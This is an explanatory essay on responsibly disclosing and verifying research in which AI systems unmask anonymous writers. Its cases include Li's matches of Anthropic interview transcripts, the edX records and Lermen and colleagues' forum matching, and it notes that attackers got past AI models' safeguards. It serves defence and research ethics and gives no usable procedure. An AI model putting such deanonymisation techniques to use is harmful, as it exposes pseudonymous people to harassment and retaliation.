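In October 2026 a team tested whether an AI system could identify who wrote anonymous workplace reviews. The 300 volunteers had written such reviews and agreed to the test. The system, which the team had finished tuning beforehand, used commercial models to compare the reviews with 20,000 public professional profiles, and it could decline to name anyone. Of the 200 volunteers with a profile in the pool, it correctly identified 62 (31%), named the wrong person for 10 (5%) and named no one for 128. It also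 named someone for four of the 100 volunteers without a profile in the pool. Overall, 62 of the 76 names it gave (82%) were correct. Each attempt cost less than $5. Removing dates, job titles and project details reduced correct identifications to 24. People who fear retaliation may write more carefully than the volunteers did and be harder to identify. The team deleted the names after scoring. It has withheld its prompts, settings, code and processed data because they would make the attack easy to repeat.

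The team did not name the review website, because its users would be the obvious next targets and the advice applies to any similar site. It did not name the AI models either. Readers can tell from the date and the word "commercial" that the attack needed nothing unusual, but a researcher tracking progress would need more. The team could list all the models it tried without revealing which one did which job.

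The summary describes the system's input and output but not how it narrowed 20,000 profiles to one. It also omits the tuning history, which would show attackers which approaches to avoid. Instead, the team states that it finished tuning before the test. Without that assurance, a reader might suspect that the team had tried 20 versions on the same volunteers and reported the one that happened to score best.

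The team gave no results by employer or profession, because some of those groups might contain only two or three volunteers. It also gave no example, although a disguised one might have made the risk more vivid. Former colleagues often know exactly who worked on which project and when, so the disguise would have had to change nearly everything.

The hardest choice was whether to include the sentence about dates, job titles and project details. Attackers can learn from it which clues matter, and the team could have written only that redaction helps. But a person about to post a review can act on the specific version, and an attacker would look at job titles anyway. The team left out how much each kind of detail contributed, which reviewers don't need if they are advised to remove all three.

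## Warning data holders and AI developers

Before publishing, researchers can privately warn the organisations able to reduce the risk. Computer security researchers call this coordinated disclosure and have an established routine for it. Suppose a researcher discovers that a clinic's booking app lets any patient read other patients' appointments. The researcher writes privately to the company that makes the app, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the fault. The engineers confirm the fault, judge how serious it is and write a fix. Both sides know from the start when the researcher will publish, often 90 days after the report, so the company has time to work but cannot ignore the problem indefinitely. The researcher publishes the details once patients have had time to install the fix, when attackers can do little with them.

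Deanonymisation disrupts nearly every step of the usual process for disclosing software vulnerabilities. There may be no fix, and several organisations may share responsibility. When Lermen and colleagues matched forum accounts to professional profiles, one company ran the forum, another hosted the profiles and others supplied the AI models. Each could fairly argue that the rest should act first. The forum's users have no patch to install, even if somebody manages to reach them. In their ethics statement, the researchers do not mention warning any of these companies before publication, although one of the six worked at Anthropic.

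### Li's warning to Anthropic

Anthropic released its 1,250 interview transcripts on December 4, 2025, and Li emailed the company the next day. Li explained the method, results and implications in the emails, and included a few matched interviews for Anthropic to check. Li asked the company to take the dataset down, or at least hide it temporarily, and to tell participants about the risk and ask again for their consent.

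The dataset's main contact and Anthropic's privacy team replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts. Anthropic had also advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. The company considered its redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified in the dataset's description that participants had consented to the release of raw transcripts. Li reports no further action by January 8, 2026, 34 days after the first email.

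The two sides disagreed about whether a correct match showed that anything had gone wrong, but Li describes no dispute about whether the matches were correct.

Anthropic had a reasonable case for leaving the dataset up. In its announcement of the interviews, Anthropic (2025) wrote that all participants had given informed consent to the release. Adults are entitled to publish their opinions. If the participants understood that strangers would read every word, and that they should leave out anything identifying, then the redaction was an extra protection and its failure broke no promise. Taking the dataset down because of six matches would also have stopped outside researchers from using any of the 1,250 interviews.

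Li answers that people can agree to publication without expecting anyone to identify them. Following its script for the general workforce, the AI interviewer told participants that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you", which they could easily have taken as a promise of anonymity. This is weaker evidence of what the six scientists expected, but they would have found Anthropic's advice hard to follow because the interviews were about their own research. In Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026), Li adds that people reveal information gradually in such interviews and "may not fully realize what they have shared".

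The participants' consent is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic had no right to publish the transcripts. It is a weaker reason for leaving them online after Li's email, because the participants agreed before anyone had shown how easily a chatbot could identify some of them. They also could not consent for their colleagues. If a transcript matches a paper with five authors, four people who may never have spoken to the interviewer are suspected of making the remarks in it.

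Li's request for renewed consent was the stronger of the two. Anthropic had recruited participants through crowdworker platforms, which usually let researchers message workers without learning their names. Participants could have been asked whether they wanted to stay in the dataset. It was only a day old, so hiding it while they decided would have inconvenienced researchers very little.

### What has happened since January 2026

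Anthropic kept to its position. In February a spokesperson told Northeastern University that participants had known their responses would be public and that the company had not attributed any response to an individual. The spokesperson added that it follows rigorous de-identification procedures in research where people expect anonymity. Two more papers have since described attacks on the same transcripts, and Wen and Li told Anthropic about their 43 matches. There is no public sign that the company has withdrawn the dataset or asked the participants again.

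Anthropic has promised more protection in later interviews. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, it removed identifying details before its researchers analysed the responses, and staff checked the quotations again by hand before publication. Li's warning is probably not the reason for the basic policy, since Anthropic was already telling these participants on December 4 that it might publish "anonymized responses".

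The terms for this kind of interview have also changed. Anthropic let only its own staff access data from the sessions that Claude users completed in December 2025. For sessions since March 23, 2026, Anthropic says it may publish de-identified responses and share data with selected researchers or journalists, in line with any choices participants make during the session, which may give them more say over sharing than before.

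The clearest change came in August and concerned summaries of chatbot conversations. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups each study about 250,000 conversations with Claude, but showed them only summaries of what many users had discussed. Before publishing these summaries, the company gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to re-identify users. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the team identified nobody but linked one summary to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic plans to require substantially more users behind each summary and to run the team's linking method itself on future releases.

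Unlike Li's warning, this test came while Anthropic could still change the data. But it was easier to pass than a test of the interview transcripts would have been, because group summaries contain far less about each person. Anthropic also chose the testers and wrote the rules.

Those rules do settle in advance the question on which Li and the company disagreed. They count linking an identifiable person to something that person discussed with Claude as a harm, even if the attacker has not narrowed the search to one name. Twenty candidates might be acceptable if the conversation was about swimming, but too few if it was about ending a relationship. By this standard, Li's six matches would have counted as failures. Anthropic could reply that Claude's users, unlike the interviewees, had never agreed to publish their conversations. The appendix does not mention Li, so any influence Li had on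 the new approach is a guess.

### Cohen's warning about student records

An earlier warning had a quicker effect. In May 2014 Harvard and MIT released the records of 476,532 students who had taken courses on edX, their online learning platform. They used a technique called k-anonymity, with k set at five, so anyone searching for a student by potentially identifying details should have found at least five matching records.

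Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, showed why this was not enough. The universities had applied the rule separately to 17 sets of details, such as a student's gender, birth year, country and forum activity in one course, but an attacker might know details from several sets. When Cohen combined them all, 33,925 students (7.1%) had a unique record. Some of these would have been hard to identify because many students had left personal details blank. On a stricter count that allowed for the blanks, 9,125 were unique.

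Cohen then looked for 135 of the students on LinkedIn and matched three to named profiles, with an estimated confidence of 90% to 95%. Each had failed to complete a course, which few people would tell an employer. He reported the problem to Harvard and MIT after identifying just one student, and they promptly replaced the dataset with a heavily redacted version. The University of Chicago, where Cohen worked when the paper came out, says edX learned of the flaw and changed its data protections.

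Cohen gives no date for the warning. A catalogue entry by HarvardX (2019), Harvard's online course programme, lists a new version of its data created in November 2019, which is probably the replacement. If so, the universities replaced the original after it had been public for more than five years, and almost three years before Cohen's paper appeared. The entry calls the new version the first release and doesn't explain why it was made, so someone with an old copy would not learn from the entry that their file was unsafe.

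It was harder for Harvard and MIT than for Anthropic to dispute that there was a problem. They had released the data on the basis that it protected students' identities, as US law on student records required, so identifying even one student was evidence that this protection had failed. Cohen had also begun the work as a doctoral student at MIT, which may have helped him get a hearing. And the universities could replace the dataset with a version that had more columns and rows of course records removed, whereas an interview without its distinctive details may not be worth publishing.

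Cohen published his analysis code but did not redistribute the data, so repeating the attack requires finding a copy downloaded before the replacement.

### What each recipient can do

The publisher of a dataset usually has the most options. It can take the data down, redact more of it or restrict access to approved researchers. If it can still contact participants, it should write to all of them, not only those the researcher identified. In Li's case, writing only to the six would have required Anthropic to work out who they were, and would have left out scientists a better system might identify later.

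Researchers are often not the right people to send such warnings. Cohen's ethics board told him not to contact the students he had identified. It is alarming to hear from a stranger who has worked out who you are, and if the match is wrong, the message may reveal one person's record to another.

A forum can reach people whom nobody else can, because it can message them without knowing their real names. It could write to every user with a long posting history to explain the risk and offer a simple way to delete old posts, though people who have abandoned their accounts would miss the message. The forum could also restrict bulk downloads, as Lermen and colleagues suggest, but this would hinder archivists and honest researchers as well as attackers.

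AI developers can search their records for misuse, suspend accounts and train models to refuse. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about these measures because much of the work in their attack looks like ordinary use, such as summarising a text. False alarms are also a problem. Suppose a developer receives ten million requests, of which 100 are attempts to unmask someone. A detector that catches 99% of the attempts and flags one innocent request in 1,000 would produce 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The developer would do better to look for accounts used to investigate many people than to judge each request separately.

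### What to put in a private report

A private report should let the recipient understand the problem and decide what to do without asking for the whole attack system. It should describe what the attacker needs to start with, how many people the researchers tried to identify, how many matches they accepted and how they checked them. It should also give the approximate cost and skill required, so that the recipient can judge how urgent the problem is. The report should name the other organisations the researchers have warned, propose specific actions and give the planned publication date. Attaching the draft summary lets the recipient object to any details that would help attackers.

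The rest depends on who receives it:

| Recipient | What to add | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| **Dataset publisher** | The version tested, one or two matched records and the kinds of detail that exposed them | All other names and matches |
| **Forum or profile site** | The kind and amount of user data the attack needed, and when the researchers collected it | Usernames and extracted profiles |
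| **AI developer** | The models, test accounts and dates, and what the models refused | Names and any personal text the developer does not already hold |

If an AI developer has kept records of the test requests, it can find them using the test accounts and dates, so the researchers don't have to send the personal texts again.

A dataset publisher usually needs to see at least one real match, because a claim that "some participants are identifiable" is easy to dismiss. The researchers should choose a match that they are sure of and that would do little harm if it leaked. For example, identifying a scientist who praised a spreadsheet program is less risky than identifying one who criticised a supervisor. The researchers should encrypt the match, send it separately from the main report, and agree with the publisher on when both sides will delete it.

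Sometimes the recipient is the organisation that should not learn the names. Suppose an employer publishes an anonymous staff survey and a researcher matches the harshest answers to named employees. Sending those matches to the employer would complete the attack. If the outside firm that ran the survey knows who gave each answer, the researcher could send it the matches instead and ask it to tell the employer only whether they were right. Replacing each name with a hash would not protect the staff, because the employer could calculate the hash of every name on its payroll and compare them.

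Coordination centres can pass a report of a software vulnerability to every affected company, but a privacy researcher will often have to decide alone whom to warn first. It makes sense to start with whoever can remove the data, then tell the sites and developers that can limit further attacks. Each recipient should get only the evidence that concerns it, because every extra copy of a match makes a leak more likely.

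### Setting a deadline when there is no fix

The usual 90-day disclosure deadline in software reflects the time it takes to write and distribute a repair. If no repair is possible, the deadline should depend on how long the available protective steps take.

Removing a dataset is the most urgent of these. Suppose 50 people download a new dataset on each of its first ten days, and five a day after that. If the publisher removes it after two days, 100 people will have copies, compared with 600 if it waits until day 30. Li was therefore right to write within a day, even though the work was unfinished.

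For a newly released dataset, researchers might ask the data holder to reply within two working days, decide within a week whether to hide the data, and message participants within a month. They could publish after about six weeks. They should extend the deadline only for a specific step with an end date, such as a second round of messages to participants who have not replied. For forum posts that have been public for years, a month may be enough for the platform to restrict bulk exports and prepare a notice to users.

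If every recipient refuses to act, waiting until the deadline protects nobody, and the researchers may as well publish sooner. A long delay is also risky because others can find the same weakness.

The researchers then have to decide whether to name a dataset that is still online. Li named one, which gave its participants a chance to learn of the risk from the news. If the dataset's publisher agrees to contact participants directly, the researchers can leave it unnamed in the paper.

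## Checking a result when the procedure is private

Once a team has warned the organisations concerned and published a summary, outsiders have to decide whether to believe the summary. They can check a study in three ways. If they have the team's artefacts, they can run them to see whether the published numbers can be reproduced. They can try to get a similar result with their own method. They can also use the paper alone to check whether the conclusion follows from the numbers.

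Each check catches mistakes that the others miss. Suppose a scoring program wrongly counts every abstention as a correct answer. Anyone who reruns the program will get the same inflated score, but a second team that writes its own program probably won't. If both teams test only people who post under their real names, a whistleblower may learn very little from their scores, even if the scores agree perfectly.

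Most readers can't rerun an evaluation without its prompts, code and data. Even with them, no one could repeat the run exactly, because AI companies update and retire their models, web pages change, and a model's answers vary between runs, as they did when Desai and colleagues repeated their Reddit test. An outside checker therefore needs saved records of the original run as well as the code, and should expect a rerun to match the totals but not every answer.

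### What readers can check from the published counts

Lermen and colleagues report 251 names (226 correct and 25 wrong) and 86 abstentions for their 338 Hacker News users. Readers can confirm the 67% recall and 90% precision from these counts, and can reproduce the researchers' range for the precision with a standard formula for sampling error.

The counts leave out one user. If the system identified that user correctly, recall rises from 66.9% to 67.2%. If it identified them wrongly, precision falls from 90.0% to 89.7%, and if it abstained, neither figure changes. The omission therefore barely affects the result. It may be a typing error or a lost record, but readers can't tell which without the records. They can detect it only because the paper reports counts as well as percentages.

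The counts for the two smaller Reddit tests add up. Among 25 academics, the system named 13 correctly and five wrongly, and abstained on seven. Among 36 people discussing their careers, it named nine correctly and one wrongly, and abstained on 26. The 90% precision in the careers test is based on only ten guesses, and the same formula gives a range of about 60% to 98%, so it is much weaker evidence than the identical percentage for Hacker News.

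A larger discrepancy appears in the test that matched professional profiles to a pool of 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The main result is 45.1% recall at 99% precision, with a margin of about three points either way. Later, when discussing the effect of pool size, Lermen and colleagues give 33.0% for what appears to be the same system, pool and precision. The second figure may come from a different run or setting, but readers can't check. The main comparison holds with either figure, since the method adapted from the Netflix study reached only 0.1% recall.

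This kind of arithmetic catches reporting mistakes, but it can't show whether the 226 names were correct or whether a few real names left in the profiles made the task too easy.

### A second attack on the same interviews

Anthropic's interview transcripts are unusual in that two teams have attacked them, each with its own method. Li accepted matches for six of 24 scientists, or 25%. Lermen and colleagues later judged that their system had correctly identified nine of 33, or 27%.

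The two rates are close, but the groups differed. Li's 24 scientists had mentioned published work, while Lermen and colleagues chose 33 who had talked about their past research. As a share of all 125 scientists, the results are 4.8% and 7.2%. Lermen and colleagues also knew that Li had succeeded, and they used the same general kind of AI system. Even so, their result is good evidence that Li's success didn't depend on something unusual in the withheld prompts or code.

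Neither figure can be fully verified, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because neither team had a list of the scientists' names and both judged the matches by hand. Lermen and colleagues rejected two of their system's 11 answers because the transcript contradicted the candidate's academic profile. They accepted the other nine, but a transcript might also fit a colleague who worked on the same project. The reported precision of 82% is correct only if all nine are right, and if two are wrong, the precision is 64%.

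Anthropic received a few of Li's matches, but Li doesn't mention the company confirming them.

Lermen and colleagues compare their number of matches with Li's but don't say whether their nine include Li's six. Someone both teams trust could easily compare the two lists and publish three numbers: how many transcripts the teams matched to the same person, how many they matched to different people, and how many only one team matched. Wherever the teams chose different people, at least one team is wrong. Agreement would be encouraging but not conclusive, because both teams read the same transcripts and searched the same web, so the same misleading paper could have led them both to the wrong person. Only the participants, or an organisation that can contact them, could confirm the matches.

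### Whether the conclusion follows from the numbers

Readers can often test a paper's reasoning without any artefacts. Lermen and colleagues measured how recall fell as the candidate pool grew, then fitted a straight line in which recall drops by about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase in the pool. At 90% precision, the line gives a recall of 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. Readers can confirm both numbers from the published formula, and the line fits the measured points well.

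But the largest pool they tested had 89,000 accounts, so the last estimate goes more than a thousand times beyond the data. The results support the claim that matching works across a whole forum, but extending it to the internet is a conjecture, as the researchers call a similar estimate in their Reddit test.

Outsiders are less able to check whether the models relied on memory. The models may have seen the Reddit and Hacker News posts in training and might recognise some users from memory rather than by reasoning. Lermen and colleagues reply that their system did better when the models reasoned for longer, so memory alone cannot explain its success. This is a fair argument, but it doesn't show how much memory contributed. Someone with access to the system could find out by testing it on posts written after the models' training ended.

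### Letting selected people see the files

Many computer science conferences have an artefact committee, made up of volunteers who try to run the code behind accepted papers. If they succeed, readers know that the code works and gives roughly the published numbers. The volunteers usually have only a few days, so they are unlikely to notice that a test profile still contains the person's old username. For a deanonymisation study, the researchers would also have to trust the volunteers with a working attack and a file on real people. The direct cost of rerunning the Hacker News test would be modest, between $338 and $1,352 at one to four dollars a profile. Such reviews are routine for ordinary security research, but neither Li nor Lermen and colleagues mention one.

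An independent auditor can spend weeks checking the result. They can read the logs, look up the original profiles, search for leaked names and rerun part of the test on the team's own computers, so that no copies leave the building. A good audit shows that the numbers came from the test the paper describes. Readers must trust the auditor's competence and independence, which is harder if the team chose and pays the auditor.

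In an example from software security, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired outside experts to check software flaws its model had found. The experts reviewed 198 reports, agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them and coming within one level in 98%. Readers could learn these results while the flaws stayed secret.

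Controlled access lets approved researchers change the test as well as repeat it. They might remove a suspicious group of profiles, add people who have no match, or try a new method of redaction. In the safest version, they send their program to the team's server and receive only totals. The team must trust everyone it admits. Someone outside the team should have a say in admissions, so that outsiders don't have to rely on the team alone to admit its critics. Running the server and handling applications also requires staff for as long as the data exist. Medical and census researchers have worked this way for years, and Wen and Li plan to offer controlled access to their fictional interviews.

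Some developers of biology tests for AI also keep their questions private and let selected companies or institutes run the tests. Secrecy there has the added benefit of keeping the answers out of the data companies use to train new models, but it means most scientists can't judge whether the questions are any good.

### Committing to files in advance

A cryptographic commitment lets a team prove later that it had a certain file on a certain date. Before the test, the team puts its list of people, the right answers, the prompts, the settings and the rule for accepting a match into one file. It calculates the file's hash and publishes it somewhere that records the date. After the test, it gives the file to an auditor, who recalculates the hash and checks whether it matches the published one.

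If a hash published before the test matches the settings and test set used, the team can't have dropped difficult people or relaxed its rule after seeing the results. This matters for studies such as the one by Lermen and colleagues, who tuned one version of their system on one set of Reddit users and took the final figures from another. Readers have to trust that they kept the two sets separate, and a dated hash of the final settings and test set would have supported that claim.

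Publishing a hash takes almost no effort and requires little trust, but it proves only that the file existed and hasn't changed. Carlini and colleagues published hashes of documents about unrepaired flaws, and note that the files "could be empty" as far as a reader can tell. They promised to release each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw. A deanonymisation team can't make the same promise, because no repair would make a list of names harmless. It would have to open the file to an auditor only. The auditor should also ask how many hashes the team published, since a team could publish hashes for ten versions of a test and reveal only the version with the most favourable result.

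A hash protects a secret only if nobody can guess the secret. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes testing models on dangerous subjects, such as bioterrorism, with public questions and hashed answers. Anyone can hash a model's answer and see whether it matches, but the published list doesn't reveal the answers. The answers must be obscure and have only one correct spelling. Anyone could find a yes-or-no answer by hashing both options. To slow down guessing, Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash function that takes one processor core about a minute per hash.

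That is too fast to protect a name. If the answer is one of 89,000 known accounts, a single core could try them all in 62 days, and 100 cores could do it in 15 hours. A language model could shorten the search by putting the most likely accounts first. Even an unbreakable hash would be dangerous for real people, because an attacker could use it to check which guesses were right. Hashing each answer separately is therefore suitable only for tests on invented people. For real people, the team should hash the whole file together with a long random string that it keeps secret.

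### Running the test on secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner can't look into. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used this to let an auditor test a model without the auditor revealing the questions or the developer revealing the model.

The sealed area starts from a published program, and the hardware signs a statement identifying that program. The developer and the auditor each check the statement, then send in the encrypted model and test. The program runs the test and releases a single overall result. The hardware signs a second statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and the program posts that statement to a public log. Users can later ask for proof that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

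Readers then know that a particular model, program and dataset produced a particular score, but not whether the dataset was accurate. If a deanonymisation team had entered the wrong name for 30 people, the hardware would still certify the incorrect score.

Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, which in this prototype was Amazon. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into such sealed areas. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which statement to believe, but each extra machine is another place the secrets could leak from.

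The prototype ran three ordinary benchmarks on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers had to compress to fit. They put the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, the usual hardware for AI. But their price table lists $5.80 for the prototype and $0.12 for a graphics processor per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which is a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure is consistent with an ordinary processor without the sealed area. They expect newer secure graphics processors to cut the overhead to as little as five times.

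Suppose a matching test covers 1,000 people and uses 20,000 tokens for each. On one of the prototype's machines, it would cost about $1,160 and take four months, compared with $24 and just over a day on a graphics processor. The cost is affordable, but the delay would be a serious nuisance. A small compressed model would also probably perform much worse than the commercial models that Lermen and colleagues used, and testing those models would require their owners to load them into the sealed area. A test that searches the live web fits the design even less well, because its results depend on outside pages that nobody can seal in.

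### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true. In March 2026 Google's quantum computing group used one to announce an attack without releasing the instructions. The group had found a way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin and many other systems, using far fewer computing resources than earlier methods. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders need to know how many resources such an attack would take, but not how to carry it out.

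The secret was a circuit, a list of operations for the quantum computer to perform. The researchers published a checking program that takes a circuit, calculates its hash, runs it on 9,024 test inputs and stops if any answer is wrong. The program also checks that the circuit stays within a stated size. They then used software to produce a short proof that the program had run to the end on a circuit with the published hash. Anyone can check this proof without seeing the circuit.

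The researchers couldn't pick easy inputs, because the program generates them from the circuit itself. If the circuit were wrong on more than 1% of all possible inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or less than one in 10³⁹. The statement they proved reveals two general facts about their approach, both already standard in the field.

*Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) urged other teams to do the same. About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits forged a better proof. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (Trail of Bits, 2026) explains that mistakes in the checking program let a researcher submit a circuit that broke the rules of quantum computing and hid its most resource-intensive operations, so the program counted none of the almost six million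 it used. Google's original verification software accepted the forgery.

Google corrected the program, and its scientific claim was unaffected. But the episode shows that readers of such a proof still have to trust the checking program, the software that turns it into a proof, and the few specialists who can examine both, even though they no longer have to trust the scientists' honesty. Trail of Bits could find the mistakes only because Google had published the program with good documentation.

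A more familiar kind of check came on June 1, when André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits that needed similar resources, which he had derived from the Google group's earlier papers. Craig Gidney, a member of that group, welcomed the result. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) now thinks such work should be published openly, because the proofs bring negligible benefits and announcing a secret prompts people to look for it. Schrottenloher's circuits were better evidence than the proof for anyone who had doubted the claim, because other researchers could examine them directly.

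The method can also cover AI tests. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) produced proofs that a hidden model had reached a stated score on a public dataset. They demonstrated this on small image classifiers and language models, among others. Producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model, and a language model needs a separate proof for every token it writes. A proof for a large commercial model reading years of forum posts would require far more computation than anything they demonstrated.

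Deanonymisation also differs from the circuit case because no calculation, even on a faster computer, can establish that a certain woman wrote a certain post. A computer can work out whether a circuit gave the right answer, so the proof there can cover correctness itself. A deanonymisation team could easily prove that 226 of its 251 guesses match a hidden list of names, but readers would still have to trust the list.

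### How many guesses an auditor should check

Someone therefore has to compare a sample of guesses with evidence from outside the study. Suppose a team claims 90% precision when the true figure is 75%. An auditor picks guesses at random, checks them and accepts the claim if at least 90% are correct. With 20 checks, the team passes if 18, 19 or 20 are correct. The chances of these outcomes are 6.7%, 2.1% and 0.3%, or about 9% in total. More checks make a lucky pass much less likely:

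| Guesses checked | Chance of passing if true precision is 75% | Chance of passing if true precision is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9% | 68% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 62% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 58% |

The last column shows that a team whose claim is exactly right would fail the audit about a third of the time or more, because accuracy in a random sample often falls slightly below the true figure. With a lower pass mark of at least 84 correct out of 100 guesses checked, the accurate team passes 98% of the time and the inaccurate one only 2%.

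These calculations hold only if the auditor draws the sample. Suppose the system made 251 guesses and 188 (75%) were correct. An author who chooses 50 guesses to show the auditor can easily choose 50 correct ones. An honest author may unintentionally choose mostly correct guesses by offering the cases with the clearest evidence.

The expert review of Anthropic's software-flaw reports has a mild form of this problem. The company sends its experts the flaws it has ranked as most serious, so the 198 reports they reviewed were probably not a random sample. Carlini and colleagues estimate from these reports that thousands of other findings are also serious, but state that this assumes the results hold for the rest. The experts' agreement is good evidence about reports like those they saw, but weaker evidence about the others.

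Before the draw, the team should commit to the full list of guesses so that it can't remove wrong ones. The list should also include abstentions and anyone the team excluded, because leaving out difficult people would inflate recall even if the guesses stayed the same.

An auditor checking 20 or 50 people should draw the sample with fresh random numbers after receiving the hash of this list. If the hash itself determined the sample, much as Google's program generated its inputs from the circuit, an author could add a space to the file, get a new hash and a new sample, and repeat until a sample passed. With 20 checks and a 9% chance of passing, this would take about 11 attempts on average, which a computer could make in well under a second. Google was safe from this because its chance of a lucky pass was tiny.

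Sampling also limits the harm to privacy, since the auditor learns 100 identities instead of all 251. It wouldn't help with the Anthropic interviews, where there are so few matches that an auditor should check every one. Even a full check would leave the accuracy of the matching uncertain. If matches of this kind were right only 75% of the time, there would still be about an 8% chance that all nine that Lermen and colleagues accepted were correct.

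## How much protection withholding gives

Audits, sealed hardware and cryptographic proofs take time and money, and researchers need them only because the procedure is private. It therefore matters how much secrecy slows attackers down, which depends on the attacker's skill and on how many people they want to unmask.

### What missing code costs different attackers

The costs in this table are rough estimates:

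| Attacker | Skill, money and patience | Cost of missing code |
|---|---|---|
| **Casual user** | Cannot program; will spend a few dollars and an evening | Almost nothing, because this person would only use a chatbot |
| **Determined individual** | Has one target, a few hundred dollars and months of spare time | Little for one target; weeks of learning for a large search |
| **Criminal group** | Wants many victims and can hire a programmer | A few weeks' wages |
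| **State** | Employs specialists and may be able to demand a platform's records | Almost nothing |

A casual user probably couldn't run the code anyway and will ask a chatbot instead, which is sometimes enough. Li had about as much success with consumer chatbots as with purpose-written code, and Desai and colleagues needed only one question.

Some of the withheld material would not help a jealous former partner, who has a single target. Lermen and colleagues got their best results in one of their Reddit tests with a step that works only on a large batch of targets, and they say it is not feasible against one person.

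Criminals who want to unmask a whole forum would find the code useful, but they can pay a programmer to write a substitute. Four weeks of work at $60 an hour costs $9,600. Running the finished system on 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000, so hiring the programmer would add about 24% to 96% to that cost. This might deter a small gang but not a profitable one.

Withholding the attack procedure mainly stops people who want to unmask many accounts but can neither write the software nor pay someone else to. With the procedure, they could do a lot of harm, for example by exposing everyone in a support group. But AI coding agents, which write and run software from plain instructions, may soon give them the skill they lack.

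### The evidence since January 2026

Lermen and colleagues reported their attack on the Anthropic interviews about a month after Li's paper appeared in January 2026. They did not use Li's approach to getting past AI models' safeguards, so keeping those details secret did not hinder them.

This shows that skilled researchers could succeed without the withheld material. Lermen and colleagues were a team of six with experience in attacking AI systems, so their success is weak evidence of what an unskilled attacker could do. It also doesn't show how long it takes to rebuild the withheld material, because they designed their own system for a wider study and may have started before Li's paper came out.

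There have been no widely reported cases since February 2026 of anyone rebuilding either team's system from its paper or using it to unmask a stranger. This is only weak evidence that withholding has worked, because successful attacks rarely become public.

Antipov reported in August 2026 that new products link leaked data, accounts, addresses and locations, so harassers no longer need an investigator's skills. Because these products start from a name, they don't replace a system that finds the name behind a pseudonym. But they make a correct identification more dangerous, since anyone who has the name can quickly find the person's address.

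An earlier case shows how hard it is to judge the effect of secrecy. In autumn 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated smart glasses that could identify passers-by and find personal details about them. They kept their code private and published advice on how to get out of the databases involved. Their code mainly joined existing services, so any programmer who saw the demonstration knew that the idea worked and roughly what it required. If someone later built similar glasses, withholding the code might still have delayed them, and if nobody did, the reason might be a lack of interest.

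### How well AI agents rebuild tools from a description

Controlled experiments give better evidence. The closest comparison comes from biology, where some developers keep the code of AI design tools private, partly to prevent misuse. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could rebuild such tools from published descriptions. The agents received either a paper's abstract or its full text, along with training data and 12 hours on one graphics processor, but no internet access. The researchers compared each rebuilt tool with the original on one main measure of performance.

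The table gives the rebuilt tools' scores as a percentage of the original's, averaged over four agents:

| Original tool | From the abstract | From the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Molecule-design tool with private code** | 101% | 100% | $13 |
| **ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences** | 85% | 92% | $19 |
| **RFdiffusion3, which designs protein structures** | No clear success | No clear success | $31 |

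Keeping the code private gave the molecule-design tool almost no protection on this measure, and publishing only the abstract would have given almost none either. But the measure was easy, and an agent that matched it had not necessarily reproduced everything the tool could do.

For ProteinMPNN, the researchers ran the original training code within the same 12 hours, and it reached only 89% of the published performance. Claude Opus 5 averaged 101% working from the abstract alone, so having the code would not have helped it much. Some of that success may have come from memory. ProteinMPNN dates from 2022, its code is public, and in 17 of 24 attempts an automated check found signs that agents were recalling it.

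No agent managed to recreate RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three tools. GPT-5.6 Sol's version scored about as well as the original, but only because it returned near-copies of known proteins.

A deanonymisation system may be easier to rebuild than a biology tool, because it mostly combines existing models and doesn't require training a new one. But the agents in *ReproBAIT* had the right data and a way to measure their progress. An attacker would have to collect the profiles and find a way to tell right names from wrong ones. Withholding processed data may therefore protect people better than withholding code. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code alone does not secure control over a tool's capabilities, and that developers should explore controls on data.

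Agents do much worse on a broad range of papers. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce the central results of 100 machine-learning papers. The strongest agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded on 41% of the papers whose researchers had released code, data and trained models, but on only 12% of those without code. The best result on papers without code was 15%, by another agent.

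If the two groups of papers were otherwise alike, missing code would have prevented about 70% of DeepSeek's reproductions. But researchers who don't release code may also describe their methods less fully or work on harder problems. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the best available agents would probably do better than those tested. The study also excluded papers that depend on paid AI services, which Li used, as did Lermen and colleagues.

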